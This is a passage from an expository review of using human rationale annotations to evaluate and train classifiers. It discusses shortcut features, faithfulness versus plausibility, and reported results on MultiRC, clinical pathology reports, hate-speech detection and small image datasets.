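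The reader's purpose matters too. Jacovi and Goldberg describe people using highlights to dispute a model's decision, find its faults, or take advice from it. A patient who disputes a diagnosis needs to know that the hospital's name affected it. A developer needs to know whether the model used the wrong part of the report or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, and someone has to judge which part is right. A doctor who takes advice can compare the highlight with her own expectations and trust the prediction less if they disagree. In all three cases, human judgement is useful *after* the model has produced the highlight. If training had made the highlight look right without changing what the model relied on, none of these people would notice the mismatch.

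### A valid pattern that people miss

Human judgement is a poor standard when the model has found something that the annotators don't know. Dai and Goebel mention this possibility without giving a real case, but it could happen with the photographs of Indigo Buntings and Blue Grosbeaks that Tao and Shokri (2025) use in *Machine Learning from Explanations*. They describe the two species as visually identical except for beak size. An annotator who doesn't know this might mark the blue feathers as important.

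Suppose a selector learned from the labels to pick the beak. Its overlap with these marks would be low, although a birdwatcher would say it had found the right feature. Accuracy at a fixed length would favour the beak, unless something else in the photographs, such as the background, also identified the species. Highlighting the beak would still be an incomplete explanation, because it wouldn't show which of the beak's size, shape or colour mattered.

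The beak and the hospital's name would look alike at first, because both predict the label in the training data and both differ from what most people would mark. To tell the discovery from the shortcut, someone has to test the model on data from other places or ask an expert whether the feature makes sense. Measuring overlap with ordinary annotators or accuracy on data from the same source can't distinguish them.

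### Do human marks improve the model?

Human marks can also guide training. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) examined the potential gain on MultiRC, where a model decides whether an answer to a question about a text is correct. An ordinary BERT classifier was right 68% of the time with the full text and 74% with only the sentences people had marked.

But the marks did not always help. BERT gave the wrong answer from the marked sentences in 26% of cases, and in 27% of those it had been right with the full text. This means about 7% of all answers changed from right to wrong, while about 13% changed from wrong to right. Leaving out marked words hurt performance more than adding irrelevant ones. The advantage over the full text disappeared once Carton and colleagues removed about 40% of the marked words.

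New texts come without marks, so a model has to learn to find the important sentences itself, which reduces the benefit of marking. Carton and colleagues changed the training in several ways, such as ignoring rationales that misled the model. Their improvements over BERT ranged from 0.4% on e-SNLI to 3% on MultiRC. They note that earlier attempts generally failed to improve accuracy significantly. Later experiments by Kamp and colleagues also had inconsistent results.

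### Marks or more labels?

In the largest comparison, *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify which of 69 body sites a cancer began in. Specialists had marked the words in pathology reports that supported the diagnosis, on average about 4% of the text. The researchers added each marked passage to the training data as a separate short example. As a control, they instead added the same number of new labelled reports.

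The table compares the results of a language model trained on medical text with those of a version that has extra attention over phrases. Macro F1 gives rare and common cancer sites equal weight.

| Training data | Basic: accuracy | Basic: macro F1 | Phrase attention: accuracy | Phrase attention: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Reports and 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
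| Reports and 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Adding reports helped more than adding rationales, clearly for the basic model but only slightly for the other. The comparison may favour the added reports. According to the paper, specialists marked words when they disagreed with an automatic system's diagnosis, so the marked reports may be unusual. The added reports, like most of the test reports, had no marks. The control also matches the number of examples but not the cost of making them.

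The results were erratic with few rationales. For kidney cancer, the basic model's F1 was 0.521 without rationales, 0.554 with 500, and 0.432 with 1,000. Selecting rationales by their sufficiency scores did not make the gains reliable.

In another experiment relevant to the hospital example, the basic model's accuracy was 0.801 when it trained only on the marked words, 0.881 when it trained on reports *without* them, and 0.885 when it trained on full reports. The model therefore hardly needed the words that specialists considered decisive. The reports may repeat the diagnosis elsewhere, or the model may use irrelevant cues, since pathology reports also contain details about the institution. Metzner and colleagues mention both kinds of explanation, but their experiments don't distinguish between them.

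The marks also gave only a small advantage in plausibility. On 2,446 marked test reports, the attention of the model trained with rationales overlapped most with the specialists' marks. Training with additional reports gave similar overlap for single words but less for phrases. Metzner and colleagues conclude that training with more reports can produce plausibility statistically similar to that from training with rationales.

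### Guiding attention in hate-speech detection

Marks have a much larger effect on overlap when training pulls attention directly towards them. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained BERT classifiers on English and Portuguese posts with

loss = label error + α · average of (attention − human mark)²

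Human marks are 1 for marked words and 0 for the rest, and the penalty applies only to posts labelled offensive or hateful. With α = 0, the model learns from the labels alone, so changing α compares learned attention with human-guided attention in the same model. On the English posts, raising α from 0 to 10 increased overlap F1 from 0.122 to 0.648 and hardly changed classification performance. On the Portuguese posts, classification F1 was 0.903 without the marks and 0.910 with them.

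The higher overlap is weak evidence that the model makes its predictions differently. Both the penalty and the explanation use only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, and training can make that head match human judgement while barely changing the others. The explanations were also no more faithful by one measure, the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed. The average drop was 0.417, compared with 0.447 in earlier work that used an ordinary BERT's attention.

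A model can focus on the words people consider important and still give the wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, a post labelled "hate speech" compares refugees to rabid foxes. The ordinary model spread its attention over neutral words and gave that label a probability of 7%. With guidance, its attention moved to the words people had marked and the probability rose to 39%, but "offensive" was still higher, at 60%.

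The effect on fairness was small. One measure is how well the model separates toxic from normal posts that mention particular social groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This score stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 for all values of α. The ordinary BERT from earlier work scored higher, at 0.762, but the marks don't explain the difference, because the score was just as low without them. Eilertsen and colleagues also point out that marks cost more than labels, which makes the method harder to use for new topics and languages.

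### When labels leave too many possibilities

Human marks are more useful when there are few examples. Tao and Shokri trained small image networks by alternating two steps. The first is ordinary training on the labels. The second masks everything outside a marked region and trains an added layer so the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for the marked region.

In one task, networks had to tell simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round heads. Tao and Shokri then tested the networks on the heads alone to see whether they had learned the intended rule. The table shows the average percent accuracy of 30 networks trained on equal numbers of foxes and cats.

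| Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| 500 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 91.6 |

Training on 50 images with marks worked about as well as training on 500 with labels only. Two networks trained on the same 50 images agreed on 92.7% of their predictions with the marks, compared with 56.0% without them. Marks help most here because many rules can fit a small set of labels, as in Ross and colleagues' images, where two rules were valid. Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty also used human guidance but helped much less, so it matters how the marks are used.

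Tao and Shokri estimate that labelling an image costs 1.2 cents and marking a region costs 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs as much as four labels. The 50 marked images would cost $2.40 and the 500 labelled ones $6.00, so marking is cheaper in this case. But for some tasks Tao and Shokri report only a threefold reduction in the number of images. Labels alone would be cheaper for those tasks if more images were available, which they may not be for rare diseases. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from two sets of artificial drawings and one small set of bird photographs.

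### Marks from a language model

Researchers can also reduce annotation by letting a model extend or replace the human marks. In *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026) asked people to mark words in tweets about disasters, but not the pictures. Their model learns to find the important words, then scores each part of the picture by how well it matches one of them. If the words "roofs off" explain the label "infrastructure damage", the damaged roofs in the picture should score highly. This avoids annotating pictures but depends on the text describing what they show. Human judgement still shapes the picture scores, because the model learned from human marks which words matter.

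A language model could also mark the words, without a human annotator, but its marks would not be learned from the task's labels. Suppose someone relabelled the radiology reports by whether the hospital was in a city. A select-then-predict model trained on the new labels would learn to select the hospital's name. A language model prompted to mark signs of cancer would still mark the same words, because it learned which words matter from its earlier training text, most of which was written by people.

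This outside knowledge can help. A language model would probably not mark the hospital's name as a sign of cancer, so its marks could steer a classifier away from that shortcut. For the same reason, the marks would not reveal that the dataset contains the shortcut. They could also introduce new errors. For example, a classifier trained on the marks that Liu and colleagues got from Llama 3.1 8B might learn to judge a beer's appearance by praise for its taste.

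In one comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a language model on the task labels before it marked the text, so its marks combined outside knowledge with importance learned from the labels. To find out what each contributes, researchers could train three copies of the same classifier, one with marks from people, one with marks from an untuned language model and one with marks from a selector trained only on labels, then test them on data in which the shortcut no longer works.
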